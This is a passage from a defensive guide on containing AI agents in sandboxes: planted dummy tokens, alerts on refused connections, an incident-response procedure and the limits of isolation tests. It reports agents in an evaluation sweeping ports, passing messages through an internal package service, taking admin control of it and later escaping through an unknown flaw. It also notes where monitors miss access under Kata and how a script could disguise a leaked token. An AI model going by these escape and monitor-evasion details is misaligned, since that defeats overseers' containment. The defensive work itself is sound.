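The obvious place for a dummy token is the path where Kubernetes normally puts its token, which Podala Narasimha's Tetragon rule already covers. The rule triggers when the kernel opens an existing file, so it may never trigger without a dummy. Under Kata, the guest kernel opens the file, so a monitor on the node will usually miss the access, and the firm would have to run the monitor inside each virtual machine. The acceptance test should read the dummy, confirm that an alert arrives, and fail if it finds any other token.

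The launcher can also search returned results for the dummy's value, although a script could disguise it.

Refused connections are another useful signal, because the firm's chart scripts don't need to connect to anything. A single refusal may come from a Python library checking for updates, but attempts to reach many addresses or ports deserve an immediate response, as do repeated crashes. In Marchand and colleagues' longer runs, the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts.

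### Responding to an alarm

Monitoring is of little use if staff don't act on its alerts. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a sweep of network ports in its research environment. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory, an internal service for software packages, to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, after Artifactory had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI later traced this to the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

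The example firm should therefore decide in advance that contact with a planted secret stops the session automatically. A false alarm costs one customer an interrupted session. The response then has three steps:

1. **Stop the sandbox.** The launcher cuts off its network access, refuses the session any new sandboxes, saves a copy of the disk and shuts the sandbox down. Deleting it first would destroy evidence. OpenAI likewise preserved Artifactory's storage when it took the service offline.
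2. **Revoke its credentials.** These include the session's proxy token and any signed links. If the proxy's log shows unexpected requests, the firm also replaces the customer's OAuth token. If the script may have escaped, the firm stops every sandbox on that node and replaces the node's credentials.
3. **Check what it returned.** The firm withholds the session's files and answers, reviews the tool calls that followed, and ends the conversation, because the injected text may still be in the prompt. Engineers should inspect copies of the files in a separate environment. A checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), written for agent benchmarks, adds that they should never evaluate returned text as code. The firm then looks for the same upload in other sessions and informs the affected customers.

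Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action for disabling an agent. The firm can rehearse its response on the test copy by triggering an alarm with a dummy secret and timing each step.

### What a pass cannot show

A platform can pass every test and still have an unknown flaw. After the July 5 discovery, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and resumed its evaluations on July 7. On July 9, its network controls stopped an agent's attempt to reach the internet, so a simple test of outside connections would have passed. The agent then got out through another, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

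On the example platform, such a flaw could be in Kata, KVM, the processor or the launcher. More testing makes an undiscovered flaw less likely but can't rule it out. Marchand and colleagues warn that even when a model finds no escape within a given budget, there may still be one. A clean public record is also weak evidence. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published vulnerabilities in libkrun, the software that isolates microsandbox's virtual machines, but they found no academic study of it and no fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input) by its developers. They classify its record as unmeasured.

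The test also covers only isolation. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) points out that other claims about a system need their own evidence. Passing every check doesn't show that the growth figures in a chart are correct, or that the model will email them to the right colleague.

The firm can do more about flaws that are already public. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that developers of isolation software generally had patches ready when they disclosed a flaw, but that products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. The firm should therefore check the installed versions of Kata, the guest kernel and the node's kernel against their security announcements at each release.
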